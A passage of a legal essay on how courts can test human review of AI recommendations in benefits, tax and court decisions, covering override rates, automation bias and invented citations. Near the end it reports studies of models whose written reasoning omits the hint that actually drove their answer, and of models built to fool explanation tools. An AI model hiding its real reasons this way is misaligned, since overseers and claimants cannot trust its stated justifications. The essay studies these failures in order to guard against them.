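Lawyers and regulators like to know how often officials override a system because an agency can easily report the rate as a single number. Green notes that European and British data protection authorities, in their guidance, treat very frequent agreement with a system as a sign that the decision is really automated.

The rate leaves out whether the changes were right. Suppose a system recommends granting or refusing 1,000 claims and gets 100 of them wrong. Two officials each review all 1,000:

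| | Official A | Official B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations corrected | 60 | 20 |
| Right recommendations changed to wrong decisions | 20 | 60 |
| Override rate | 8% | 8% |
| Wrong decisions at the end | 60 | 140 |

Officials A and B have the same override rate, but A removes 40 errors and B adds 40. An agency worried about a low override rate could tell its staff to change one recommendation in twenty. It would then look better but treat claimants worse.

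The meaning of a zero correction rate depends on the system's accuracy, as in the NEH case. If a system is right 98% of the time, even a perfect reviewer would find nothing to correct in about a third of batches of 50 cases. Over 1,000 cases, the same reviewer should find about 20 errors, and finding none would be very hard to reconcile with careful review. So a court needs to know how often the system is wrong and how many cases the official handled.

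A high override rate can also mislead. Dane County's judge rejected the score in a quarter of cases, which a lawyer for the county could have cited as evidence of vigorous review. But the judge disagreed with the score even more often without seeing it, so most of those overrides were decisions the judge would have made anyway.

People also disagree with each other. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 22,000 bail cases in Harris County, Texas, and found that different magistrates made the same ruling on similar cases only about 55% of the time. An official may depart from a recommendation because the software made a mistake or just because of the official's own habits. A court can get some idea of which by comparing officials who handle the same kind of case. If one changes 2% of recommendations and a colleague changes 20%, the difference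 probably comes from the officials, and at least one of them deserves closer review.

### Time per case

Software usually logs when an official opened and closed a file. A very short time between the two can prove that no real review took place, since nobody can read 300 pages of medical records in one minute. A court should ask how long the official spent on each case and which documents the official opened. The average time is not enough, because a six-minute average could include a hundred refusals that an official approved in ten seconds each.

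Longer review times are much weaker evidence of whether reviewers catch AI errors. The Los Angeles caseworkers took about 37 seconds per question with a chatbot and 38 without one, and wrong suggestions still misled them. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes an experiment in which pathologists estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples. They abandoned a correct judgment because of wrong AI advice in about 7% of assessments, with or without time pressure, but their errors seemed to be larger under pressure.

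An agency's staffing figures may be enough to cast doubt on its human review. If an office has five officials and approves 4,000 AI recommendations a day, each official has about 36 seconds per case in an eight-hour day without a break. The agency would then have to explain how anyone could examine the evidence in that time, or show that the cases were simple enough to decide that quickly.

### Changes when the AI was wrong

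The most useful measures are the share of the system's errors that officials correct and the share of its correct recommendations that they wrongly change. Calculating both requires a set of cases in which someone has independently established the right answer.

Many agencies already check a random sample of their decisions. Magesh and colleagues note that federal and state teams do this every quarter for US unemployment decisions. If an unemployment office also kept the AI's recommendation for each sampled claim, it could count how many of the AI's errors its staff caught and how many they missed. Appeals are a poorer source because they include only the decisions that people contested.

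*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial with 70 American doctors, some of whom diagnosed each case themselves, then read the AI's opinion and revised their answers. Their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. An agency with figures like these could defend its process even if its staff seldom disagreed with its AI system.

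If officials miss most of an AI system's errors, a court may still find that they made the decisions themselves, but it should not accept the argument that their review makes up for the system's known faults.

### Planted errors

An agency can test its reviewers by giving them recommendations that it knows to be wrong. Researchers in Pakistan ran such a test in 2025 with 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Half the doctors received ordinary ChatGPT recommendations for six invented patients, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that the second group scored 14 percentage points lower after adjustment, although the doctors were free to ignore the advice. So an agency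 cannot rely on proof of training to show that its staff catch errors.

Experience only partly helps reviewers correct wrong AI recommendations. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from about 82% to 45.5%.

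These trials contain far more errors than a good system would make, and a reviewer who sees an error once a month may be less alert than one who sees several in an hour. An agency's own test should use realistic errors at a realistic rate. It can use closed files, as the Colorado researchers did, so that the test harms no claimant.

The reviewers should not know they are in a test. Quality staff in Colorado compared questionnaires for the same claims and preferred those written without AI during the trial to those the office had originally sent, by 56% to 26%. The trial's adjudicators may have been unusually skilled, but they may also have taken more care because they knew researchers were watching.

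A court could ask the agency for the results of any such test and the instructions staff received. A good result would support the agency's claim that its reviewers are a real safeguard. An agency that never ran a test has no direct evidence for that claim, though this does not prove that its reviewers rubber-stamp recommendations.

### Whether the reviewer saw the evidence first

Many researchers recommend that people form their own view before they see a machine's. Green mentions this as a promising way to improve oversight. The idea is that people who see a recommendation first tend to anchor on it, adjusting from it instead of starting with the evidence.

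Evidence is mixed on whether reviewers do better when they answer before seeing the AI's recommendation. Everett and colleagues found that doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85% overall and those who answered first scored 82%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Both groups did better than doctors without AI, who scored 75%. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the group that saw the AI first scored about 9 points higher than the group that answered first. The AI alone did at least as well as either group, so doctors who relied on it more could be expected to gain. With a weaker system, relying on it more would make them less accurate. In a study by Chanda and colleagues, doctors always answered first, and some still gave up correct answers.

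Everett and colleagues also found that the AI can anchor on the doctor's opinion. When doctors entered their own diagnoses before asking for the AI's, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of a sample of cases. When the AI had not received the doctor's diagnoses, this happened in 3%. An agency that describes its AI system as an independent second opinion should therefore be able to show that the system did not receive the official's view before giving its own output.

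Asking officials to record their own answer before they see the AI's recommendation helps a court mainly by creating a record. If the official wrote "grant" after reading the file and "refuse" after reading the recommendation, the court can see that the decision changed and look for the reason. If the system displays its recommendation before the official opens any documents, the court has no such evidence and must rely on the official's memory. A court can ask for screenshots showing what the official saw and in what order. An official who saw only the system's summary could not have caught an omission from it.

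### Applying an office's figures to one person

Most of this evidence describes an office's overall performance, whereas a claimant usually challenges a single decision. Staff who catch most errors can still have missed the one in her file, and careless staff sometimes review a file properly. A court can use the office's figures to decide how much to trust a reviewer's signature with no other evidence of review, but not to establish what happened in her case.

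The best evidence that a reviewer corrected an AI recommendation is a sign that the official used information the software did not have. Manchanda and colleagues could reproduce most bail rulings with a few simple rules based on court data, but 2% to 33% of rulings did not fit, depending on the magistrate. They read the hearing records for a sample of those rulings. Every one was explained by a mistake in the data, a charge from outside the county, or a detail the magistrate mentioned that was missing from the database.

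If an official confirms an AI recommendation to refuse a benefit and notes a phone call to the claimant's doctor, a court can see that somebody considered the case. The court can't tell this from a note that only rewords the recommendation, however long it is.

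## Testing the procedure: notice, hearing and a decision-maker who decides

An official who phones a claimant's doctor before refusing her benefit also gives her some chance to answer the case against her. If she had no such chance, she can challenge the decision on that ground alone. American and Canadian judges decide for themselves whether she had that chance, even where they must accept any reasonable finding about her health.

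### Two American rulings on stopped benefits

In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), welfare recipients challenged the way New York ended their payments. If a caseworker doubted that someone still qualified and a supervisor agreed, the recipient had seven days to ask a more senior official to review the decision. Recipients could make their case to that official only in writing, and could get a full hearing only after their payments had stopped.

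The Court ruled 5–3 that due process required a hearing first, because people on welfare may have nothing to live on while they wait. The hearing could be informal, but officials had to provide:

- timely notice with detailed reasons;
- a chance to speak to the official who would decide, and to question hostile witnesses;
- the option of bringing a lawyer;
- an impartial official who had taken no part in the decision under review;
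- a conclusion that rested only on the law and the evidence from the hearing, with a short statement of reasons.

In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a man whose disability payments had stopped was not entitled to the same kind of hearing. Eldridge had qualified because of chronic anxiety and a strained back. The agency sent him a questionnaire, obtained reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, and wrote to him that he seemed to have recovered. He wrote back that he had arthritis of the spine, but the agency stopped the payments.

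The Court weighed three factors, which American judges still use:

1. the private interest at stake;
2. the risk that the procedure will produce a wrong result, and the probable value of extra safeguards;
3. the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards.

The Court gave Eldridge's interest less weight than a welfare recipient's because disability insurance does not depend on need. It thought an earlier hearing would add little, because most cases depended on reports by doctors who had examined the person, and recipients could see the evidence and reply in writing. Earlier hearings would also have cost a lot. Justice William Brennan, dissenting, pointed out that Eldridge's home had gone into foreclosure and that he, his wife and their children had to sleep in one bed.

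*Mathews* also qualifies the rule that courts do not defer on procedure, because the majority gave "substantial weight" to officials' good-faith view that their own procedures were fair. An agency that never considered how its AI system affects those procedures has no such view for a court to weigh.

### An automated cut in a disability payment

Suppose a US agency uses an AI system to read the medical records of people on disability benefits. The system reports that a woman's back has improved, an official approves the finding, and the agency plans to stop her payments. Because she already receives the benefit, due process protects her. The Supreme Court has not settled whether due process also protects first-time applicants.

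The strength of her interest depends on the type of benefit. If she has disability insurance, as Eldridge did, *Mathews* suggests that the hearing can come after her payments stop. Supplemental Security Income, which goes to disabled people with very little money, is closer to the welfare payments in *Goldberg*. Congress has since softened the effect of *Mathews* by letting people who lose disability insurance on medical grounds ask for payments to continue during an appeal, though they may have to repay the money if the appeal fails.

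In the *Mathews* balance, AI most affects the risk of error. The Court trusted a paper procedure because doctors had examined the person. An AI system that reads their reports has not examined the person, and it may miss a page. The woman would need evidence about the system's errors in general, because the Court considers the ordinary run of cases, not rare exceptions. Figures on successful appeals may not be enough. In *Mathews* they ranged from 3.3% to 58.6%, depending on how the parties counted, and the Court gave them limited weight because recipients could add new evidence on appeal. Testing the system on closed files would avoid that problem, since the system and the person checking it would have the same evidence.

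The court must also estimate how much a hearing would help. An agency could argue that it would help little, citing trials in which trained people missed many of an AI system's errors, but those people had no claimant in front of them. At a hearing, a claimant can point out that the scan in her file belongs to another patient. She can do much less if the model gives too little weight to a certain kind of evidence, because neither she nor the official would notice. Independent testing would be a better safeguard against that fault.

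AI makes it cheaper to stop payments but not to hold hearings, so an agency that reviews ten times as many recipients may have to hold far more hearings. However, the U.S. Supreme Court noted in *Goldberg* that a state that keeps paying a recipient until the full hearing does not have to hold an earlier one.

#### What the notice must contain

A notice that "the system detected medical improvement" gives the woman nothing to answer. If the agency explains what it found in the March scan, she can reply, as Eldridge did about his spine.

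Neither ruling requires an agency to name its software. However, *Goldberg* does require the government to disclose the evidence behind its case so that the person can show it is untrue. On that reasoning, the duty to disclose AI use depends on what the system did:

| What the system did | What the claimant needs in order to reply |
|---|---|
| Picked her file for review, after which an official examined it afresh | The official's reasons and evidence; probably nothing about the system, unless she alleges discrimination |
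| Summarised her medical records | The summary and the records, so that she can find omissions |
| Produced a score that the official relied on | The score, the information about her that went into it, and how it affected the decision |
| Drafted the letter | Accurate reasons; the use of AI matters less if the official checked them |

British law is more direct about solely automated decisions, since people have a right to know about significant ones.

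#### When a hearing must come first

*Goldberg* requires a hearing with an official before benefits are cut if the recipient depends on them to survive. The argument for an early hearing is also stronger if the case depends on the recipient's honesty, for example because a fraud model flags that she may have been working in secret. The Court called written submissions "a wholly unsatisfactory basis for decision" where someone's truthfulness is in question.

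When the question is medical, as in Eldridge, a chance to reply in writing before benefits are cut may be enough, with a hearing afterwards. But that depends on somebody reading the reply. If the same system processes the woman's letter and an official approves the result in seconds, she has a good argument that only an earlier hearing would give her a real chance to respond.

### KMG Wires and the missing notice

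An Indian tax case shows how a challenger can win on procedure while the merits remain open. KMG Wires declared income of 3.09 crore rupees (30.9 million) for the 2023–24 assessment year. The National Faceless Assessment Centre, which assesses taxpayers without meeting them, put it at 27.91 crore. TaxHeal's *HC Quashes Assessment Order for Ignoring Supplier’s Reply and Denying Hearing* (2025) reproduces the Bombay High Court's order of 6 October 2025, which explains the difference.

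The assessing officer refused to accept purchases of about 2.16 crore from a supplier, Dhanlaxmi Metal Industries, because it had supposedly not answered an official inquiry. The officer had written to the supplier on 4 March 2025 and demanded an answer by the next day. The supplier replied on 8 March with 100 pages of invoices, transport receipts and tax returns. The officer still stated in the assessment, issued on 27 March, that no reply had come.

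The officer also added 22.66 crore for loans from the company's directors. To justify counting balances from earlier years, the officer cited three judgments that did not exist. The company never received a notice proposing this addition or any explanation of the calculation.

The tax office asked the court to leave the matter to the ordinary appeal, which the company had already filed. The office argued that the additions were right anyway, because inspectors had found no such business at the supplier's address, and said it had since corrected the false citations. The judges still annulled the assessment, the tax demand and a related penalty notice, and expressed no opinion on how much tax the company owed.

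The judges told the officer to start again, give clear notice of each proposed addition, allow time to reply, hold a personal hearing and issue a reasoned order by 31 December 2025. The officer also had to give the company at least seven days' notice of any judgment he planned to cite. This is an easy safeguard against invented authorities, because a lawyer can look them up before they affect the result.

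ThePrint's *HC quashes I-T assessment order, flags non-existent AI-generated case laws* (2025) says the court called the non-existent case law "AI-generated". The judges warned officials not to rely blindly on AI results, but they made no finding that the officer had used AI. They did not need one, since ignoring a reply and failing to give notice are unfair whatever the cause.

### When a court's own order cites invented cases

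Judges make similar mistakes, and appeal courts then have to review their orders. In the Georgia Court of Appeals' *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), a husband had obtained a divorce after giving notice by publication instead of delivering the papers to his wife. She had moved to Texas, and argued that he had not tried hard enough to find her. The trial judge's order refusing to reopen the case cited two non-existent decisions. The husband's lawyer appeared to have drafted the order.

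The wife had not supplied a transcript of the hearing. Normally that would have defeated her challenge to the judge's factual findings, because appeal courts presume that trial judges follow the law. The court held that the invented cases rebutted the presumption and made meaningful review impossible. It cancelled the order, sent the case back for a new hearing and fined the lawyer $2,500, the maximum it could impose. It made no finding on "who (or what)" had inserted the cases.

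In *Payne v. State* (2026), a murder case before the Georgia Supreme Court, a prosecutor had drafted an order with false citations and the trial judge had adopted much of it. The justices sent the case back for a new order. Court TV's *Payne appeal sent back to trial court as justices sanction prosecutor* reports that they barred lawyers on either side from writing it.

### Whoever hears must decide

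American law has long required the person who decides a case to consider the evidence in it. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the agriculture secretary had capped agents' fees at the Kansas City stockyards, and the agents alleged that he had neither heard nor read the evidence. The Supreme Court wrote that "the one who decides must hear," but allowed assistants to collect, sift and analyse the evidence. When the case returned in 1938, the Court overturned the secretary's order because he had adopted findings drafted by the government's own advocates, which the agents had had no chance to answer.

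An official may therefore read an AI summary, just as the secretary could use a subordinate's analysis, as long as the official then considers the evidence. But in *Goldberg*, the Court refused to let caseworkers present a recipient's side to the decision-maker, because they had usually gathered the facts against her. A system that flags a woman for fraud and then summarises her defence is in much the same position.

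The principle that the person who decides must consider the evidence is difficult to enforce. In its fourth *Morgan* ruling, in 1941, the US Supreme Court held that lawyers should not have questioned the Secretary of Agriculture about how he had studied the record. Courts now make exceptions, for example where there is strong evidence of bad faith. A claimant without such evidence has to rely on documents, such as logs of which files the official opened.

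### A right to a human decision

Scholars disagree about whether fairness requires a human decision-maker. In 2008 the American law professor Danielle Citron argued for "technological due process". She wanted systems to keep an audit trail of the facts and rules behind each decision, and hearing officers to explain in detail why they relied on a computer's result. She also criticised the *Mathews* test for weighing costs one case at a time, since an expert examination of software may cost too much for one claimant's hearing but can correct the same error for everyone else.

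In 2021 Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban proposed a right to contest AI decisions, including decisions by private companies, which the US guarantee of due process does not generally bind. They pointed to existing private procedures, such as those for disputing credit card charges, and argued that a right to contest means little unless the law also sets out how the challenge works.

In 2020, Aziz Huq of the University of Chicago doubted that there is a good case for a general right to a human decision. People can be inaccurate, biased and unable to explain themselves, and an appeal to a person may bring those faults back. He preferred a right to a well-calibrated machine decision, which a government would secure through the system's design and testing.

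The experiments on human oversight support Huq where the claimant wants a person to double-check a model's judgment. They do not cover a claimant who has something new to say, like the woman with another patient's scan in her file. She needs a decision-maker, probably human for now, who can understand an unexpected point and change the result. *Goldberg* protects the opportunity to be heard by such a decision-maker, but the Supreme Court has never held that due process includes a general right to a human decision.

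### Harmless error

Courts often uphold a decision despite a procedural mistake if the result would have been the same, a principle known as harmless error. In *Shinseki v. Sanders* (2009), a case about veterans' benefits, the US Supreme Court held that the challenger normally has to show that an agency's mistake did harm. In England and Wales, a court must usually refuse a remedy on judicial review if the outcome would very probably have been much the same without the unlawful conduct.

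AI makes it hard to judge whether a procedural error changed the outcome. Suppose the system left a surgeon's letter out of its summary, and the agency says it would have stopped the payments anyway. The court has to guess what the official would have decided with the letter and without a recommendation that may have shaped the official's view. The agency could run the system again with the letter included, but getting the same result would show how the model treats the letter, not what the official would have decided. A model that undervalues such letters would also repeat its mistake. And if the woman received no proper notice, nobody knows what evidence she would have sent.

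A federal appeals court faced a similar problem in a challenge to a Mississippi law against diversity programmes in public education. *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties* (Robinson, 2026) describes a trial judge's first order, which named 11 plaintiffs who had never been in the case and cited declarations from four people who may not exist. The judge explained that a clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity on a draft that reached the public docket by mistake. The corrected order still cited a non-existent case.

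According to Law360's *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand*, an appeal judge asked whether the panel could be confident that the fabrications had not swayed the trial judge's decision. On 22 October 2026 the Fifth Circuit cancelled the trial judge's later injunction against the law and gave the case to another judge, without deciding whether the law was constitutional. The majority also found that he had misread Supreme Court precedent, so the ruling does not show whether false citations alone would have been enough to cancel the injunction.

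India's Supreme Court no longer asks whether invented precedents affected a ruling. In *Gummadi Usha Rani v. Sure Mallikarjuna Rao* (2026), a High Court had recognised that a trial court relied on fake authorities but upheld the ruling on its merits. The Supreme Court said in February that relying on such material was misconduct rather than an ordinary error.

In July 2026, the Supreme Court of India held in *Pooja Ramesh Singh v. Jammu and Kashmir Bank Ltd* that a ruling must be set aside if "even an iota" of fabricated case law enters the process, whether or not it affected the outcome. A company law tribunal had opened insolvency proceedings against a loan guarantor, citing three non-existent judgments and invented passages from real ones. An appeal tribunal agreed with the result, partly because the guarantee provided that it would survive a merger. Courts elsewhere might have found the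 errors harmless because of that clause, but the Supreme Court annulled both decisions.

This rule spares courts the guesswork and gives judges a strong reason to check their sources. It also forces them to redo decisions that were right, and the bank, which denied having supplied the false citations, had to go back to the tribunal. If courts applied the rule to benefits decisions, a claimant could lose a correct award because an official had added an invented case to the letter. The Indian rule also covers only fake precedents, so it would not help a woman whose surgeon's letter was left out of a summary.

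In her case, a court could reasonably require the agency to prove that the omission was harmless, at least if the agency kept no record of what the official saw. It could do so if the law allowed only one result, as in the Canadian citizenship case. It would also have good evidence if the official had read the letter and written down a decision before the system displayed its recommendation.

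## Testing the reasons

Suppose the agency puts the surgeon's letter back in the file, gives the woman a proper hearing and still stops her payments. The court then turns to the agency's reasons. She needs them to decide whether to appeal and what to argue, and the court needs them because it cannot judge a choice it cannot follow. Writing them also makes the official think, as the judge in the Quebec arbitration case noted. But a language model can write reasons for almost any ruling.

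### Grounds given at the time

The American rule that courts judge an agency's decision only on the grounds the agency gave at the time comes from the US Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943). While the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, was considering plans to reorganise a utility holding company, the company's managers bought some of its preferred shares. Under the latest plan, those shares would have helped give them more than 10% of the new company's common stock. The SEC found no fraud, but approved the plan only after it was changed to make the managers give up the shares for what they had paid plus 4% interest. It said it was applying principles that courts had already established for people in positions of trust.

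Courts had laid down no such rule against buying shares. The SEC then argued that its long experience of reorganisations justified a strict ban. The majority accepted that the SEC might have acted on that ground, but it had not, and its action had to be "measured by what the Commission did, not by what it might have done". Congress had given the judgment to the SEC, so a court that supplied a better reason would be taking the decision itself. By contrast, an appeal court may uphold a trial judge who reached the right result for the wrong reason, and Stack (2007) notes in *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery* that the Supreme Court regularly upholds legislation on grounds that Congress never stated.

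Justice Hugo Black, dissenting, complained that the Court was sending the case back only so that the SEC could revise its language. The SEC reached the same result again, but this time it re-examined the problem and explained how managers who buy shares during a reorganisation could use their control to push down the price or delay the plan. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the new decision in 1947.

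The Court expected a remand to make the agency consider the question afresh. An agency could instead have a language model write a better justification of the same result within minutes. A court that suspects this can ask who reopened the file between the two decisions and what they looked at for the first time.

English courts are a little more flexible, allowing officials to clarify their reasons in court but not normally to replace them. In *R v Westminster City Council, ex parte Ermakov* (1995), a family who said they had left Greece because of harassment asked the council for housing. The council's letter said that it was not satisfied that they had been harassed. An official later swore that he had believed the family but thought they could reasonably have stayed. The Court of Appeal rejected the new reason.

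These rules apply to reasons given late, but AI-written reasons can be given on time and still not be the basis for the decision. If an official clicks "refuse" because of a score and the system generates a letter a second later, the letter has the same date as the decision, but nobody had its reasons in mind when deciding.

### Contrived reasons

A separate American rule forbids pretext. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the commerce secretary had decided to ask about citizenship in the 2020 census. He said the Justice Department needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. The Court found the choice reasonable and reasonably explained, but sent the decision back because the stated reason "seems to have been contrived".

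More than 12,000 pages of internal documents showed that the commerce secretary began work on the census citizenship question about a week after taking office. Nothing from that time mentioned voting rights, the reason he later gave. His policy director did not know why he wanted the question, but thought his own job was to "find the best rationale". Officials sought a request for it from the Department of Homeland Security and an immigration office before the secretary approached the attorney general himself. The Justice Department's formal request then drew heavily on material from the secretary's own staff.

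The ruling is narrow. An agency may have unstated reasons, including political ones, alongside its stated reason, and judges inquire into officials' thinking only after a strong showing of bad faith or improper behaviour. Justice Clarence Thomas, dissenting on this point, wrote that the Court had never before invalidated an agency's action solely because it doubted the agency's sincerity. He feared endless disputes about motives.

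A language model will "find the best rationale" for anyone who asks. If an official's prompt reads "write reasons for refusing this claim", the court can see that the result came before the reasons. That does not prove pretext, because an official who has read the file and reached a view may want help putting it into words. The court can compare the official's notes with the refusal letter. If the letter relies on grounds that appear nowhere in the notes, those grounds probably came from the software.

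The rule helps much less when everyone is sincere. An official may honestly believe the explanation that came with a recommendation, even though the model's output depended on something else. In the census case, the court could compare the stated reason with evidence of what officials had actually been doing. With an opaque model, there may be no evidence of the output's real basis, and no bad faith to justify a search for it.

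### What a score can explain

Some systems produce a score, and engineers have methods for explaining it. One method divides the score among the inputs to show which raised it and which lowered it. Another looks for the smallest change in the inputs that would have produced a different result.

Take the disabled man who asked an English council for help at home. Suppose the council uses a points system in which everyone starts with 10 and needs 40 to qualify:

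| Factor | Points | Share of applicants with this factor | Effect on his score, compared with the average applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs help with washing | +20 | 80% | +4 |
| Cannot climb stairs | +15 | 60% | +6 |
| Shares his home with another adult | −12 | 75% | −3 |

All three factors apply to him, so he scores 33 and fails. The smallest change that would reverse the result is living alone, which would raise his score to 45.

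The effect of the shared home depends on the comparison. It lowered his score by 12 points compared with a similar man who lives alone, but by only 3 compared with the average applicant, because most applicants share a home too. On the second comparison, the stairs had the largest effect, and it was in his favour. Both accounts are accurate. SHAP, a widely used method, also compares each case with an average, for models far more complicated than this one.

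Neither account is a legal justification. Under the Care Act 2014, an English council does not have to meet needs that a carer is already meeting. The council may therefore have a good ground for refusing this help if the man's daughter washes him every morning, but not if she only sleeps at the house. The score treats the two cases alike, and an explanation of the score cannot show which one applies.

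Explanations of this kind can also mislead. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) describes models that decided cases by race but behaved differently on the artificial examples that the explanation methods use as probes, so the methods attributed the decisions to harmless factors. A court should be cautious if the only evidence that a system does not discriminate is an explanation the supplier generated for its own product.

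### What a language model's reasons are worth

A language model can cite the statute and the claimant's own circumstances, but from the same file it can usually write a persuasive refusal or award, whichever the official requests.

Many models now write out their working before they answer, and a court might take that working as evidence of how the model reached its answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its working mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Working that left out the hint tended to be longer than working that mentioned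 it, so length and detail do not show that the working is honest.

Newer models have replaced both of these, and exam questions differ from benefit claims, but case files are also full of hints. If a caseworker has written "I think she is exaggerating" on the file, a model may recommend refusal partly for that reason and then produce an explanation that cites only the medical evidence. A court should not accept that explanation as proof of the model's reasons. It would learn more if the agency ran the file through the model several times with the note and several times without it.

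### Why a plausible answer is not a record

General policy decisions raise the same problem on a larger scale. Coglianese, the University of Pennsylvania law professor who ran the football test with Gemini, also asked ChatGPT whether the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) should tighten its national limit for ozone in the air. *AI, Taxi Drivers, and Administrative Law* reports that ChatGPT confidently and clearly recommended lowering the limit from 70 parts per billion to 60.

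Coglianese argues that the EPA could not lawfully adopt the new limit based on that answer. Its officials would have to review the evidence on ozone and health, compare several possible limits, including the current one, and explain their choice. The model had only predicted a likely answer from existing text, much of it about this dispute.

He does not object to AI as such. If a tool does a specific, repeatable task, an agency can measure how often it is right and compare it with people. He thinks an agency that deliberately refused to use a tool it knew to be better would almost certainly be acting arbitrarily. But the EPA sets basically one national limit per pollutant, so it has no series of similar answers to check. It has to test the tool's answer by studying what each limit would do, which is the analysis it would have needed anyway.

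The argument is strongest against a bare answer to a short prompt. A current AI system could search the health studies, compare ten possible limits and draft several hundred pages of analysis. The size of the record would then prove little, and a court would have to ask whether the EPA's scientists had checked the studies and the calculations. Lauren McFerran, who directs the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the US trade union federation, makes the related point in Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* that courts look for a rational connection between the evidence and the decision, but an agency using an advanced system may not know what steps led to the output. The decision could still survive review, because the connection has to appear in the agency's reasoning. If the scientists can defend the limit from the evidence, it matters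 less how the model produced it.

Arvind Salem, writing in The Regulatory Review, is less optimistic because *State Farm* bars agencies from relying on improper factors. Salem points out that companies train language models on social media and forums, including Reddit, where racist remarks are common. An agency that follows such a model's recommendation may therefore be taking race into account with no way of knowing it.

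This goes too far if a racist remark in the training data is enough by itself, since every human official has also heard racist remarks. The better question is whether race changed the output. An agency can check this by changing only the name or nationality on a set of files and comparing the answers. Judge McMahon's comparison of the two veterans' projects in the humanities grants case was a rough version of this test. The test detects only the factors that somebody thinks to change, which supports Salem's worry.

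### Legal duties to explain

European law gives some people a right to an explanation of the system as well as of the decision. This right is most developed for solely automated decisions under the GDPR. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's summary of its ruling on the Austrian phone customer, says it may be appropriate to tell people how far different data would have changed the result, which is the smallest-change method.

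A company that must explain the procedure it actually applied cannot do so with a general description of credit scoring. Such a description would have been little help to this customer, whose credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). An explanation that a language model writes afterwards should not be enough either, unless the company can show that it matches what the scoring system did. But the right to an explanation mainly concerns how the system used the data. The man who was refused help at home would learn that his daughter's presence counted against him, and he would still need the council to say why that was lawful.

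The EU AI Act's *Article 86* also covers decisions that a person makes on the basis of an AI system's output. It applies to most of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include assessing benefit claims, screening job applicants and scoring credit. If a decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person affected considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, the organisation must explain the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The article applies only where other EU law does not already provide a right to an explanation.

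Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. The amendment that took effect in July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), did not postpone it, but did postpone the rules that classify systems as high-risk, until 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. A claimant can therefore argue that the right already exists, and an organisation can reply that no system yet counts as high-risk. No court is known to have settled the point.

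The Act will apply to operators of high-risk systems already in use before the rules start only if the systems' design changes significantly. Public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A claimant who needs an explanation now should rely on the GDPR or national law where possible.

Italy's highest administrative court, the Council of State, reached a stricter rule without a special statute. Judgment 2270 of 2019 concerned software that had assigned newly hired teachers to schools across the country. Some teachers ended up far from home although colleagues with lower rankings got the places they wanted, and nobody could explain why. The court allowed the state to automate the task but held that the algorithm must be "knowable". Judges must be able to examine who wrote it, how they developed it, how it decides, what priorities it applies and which data it uses. The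 court treated the algorithm as a legal rule in mathematical form, so officials had to be able to translate it into words and judges to review it.

In judgment 8472, later the same year, the Council of State added that an algorithm must not be the only basis for a decision and must not discriminate. It also rejected commercial secrecy as an excuse for nondisclosure, because a company that supplies software for public decisions accepts the transparency those decisions require. Italy wrote similar principles into its public procurement code in 2023.

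The Italian rule gives judges more information than the European explanation, which is meant mainly for the person affected. Like Spain's BOSCO ruling, it suits software that applies fixed rules better than large language models, because an agency cannot state how such a model weighed the documents. On a strict reading, an Italian authority could use a large language model to find or summarise documents, but not to choose between applicants.

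### Two notices for one refusal

The council could send the disabled man this notice:

> We assessed your request using our decision-support system. You scored 33 points, below the threshold of 40. Your household reduced your score the most. If you lived alone, you would have scored 45. We therefore cannot help you.

Everything in it is true, and it uses both of the engineers' methods. But he cannot tell what the council believes about his daughter or which rule it applied. The only way he can respond is to ask her to move out.

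A better notice would give the ground of the refusal:

> We accept that you cannot wash without help. We are refusing this help because your daughter already washes you every morning, and under section 18(7) of the Care Act 2014 we do not have to meet needs that a carer is meeting. She told Ms Khan by phone on 5 March that she does this and is willing to continue. Our computer system gave you a low score because you share your home. Ms Khan saw the score but based her decision on your assessment and on that call. If your daughter does not wash you every morning, or cannot continue, please tell us and we will decide again.

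He can now object that his daughter works night shifts and is rarely home before ten. A court can check whether the call took place and whether the section covers the case. Under Article 86, the notice would also explain much of what the AI system did.

A language model could write the better notice as easily as the worse one, and could include a phone call that never happened. But the better notice contains facts that can be checked against the council's own records.

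### Whether human reasons are any better

People also invent reasons after the event. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues asked volunteers to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces. They sometimes used sleight of hand to give the volunteers the rejected photograph, then asked why they had chosen it. The volunteers missed most of the swaps, and some praised features that only the rejected face had. If officials do the same, it seems inconsistent for a court to accept their reasons but distrust a model's.

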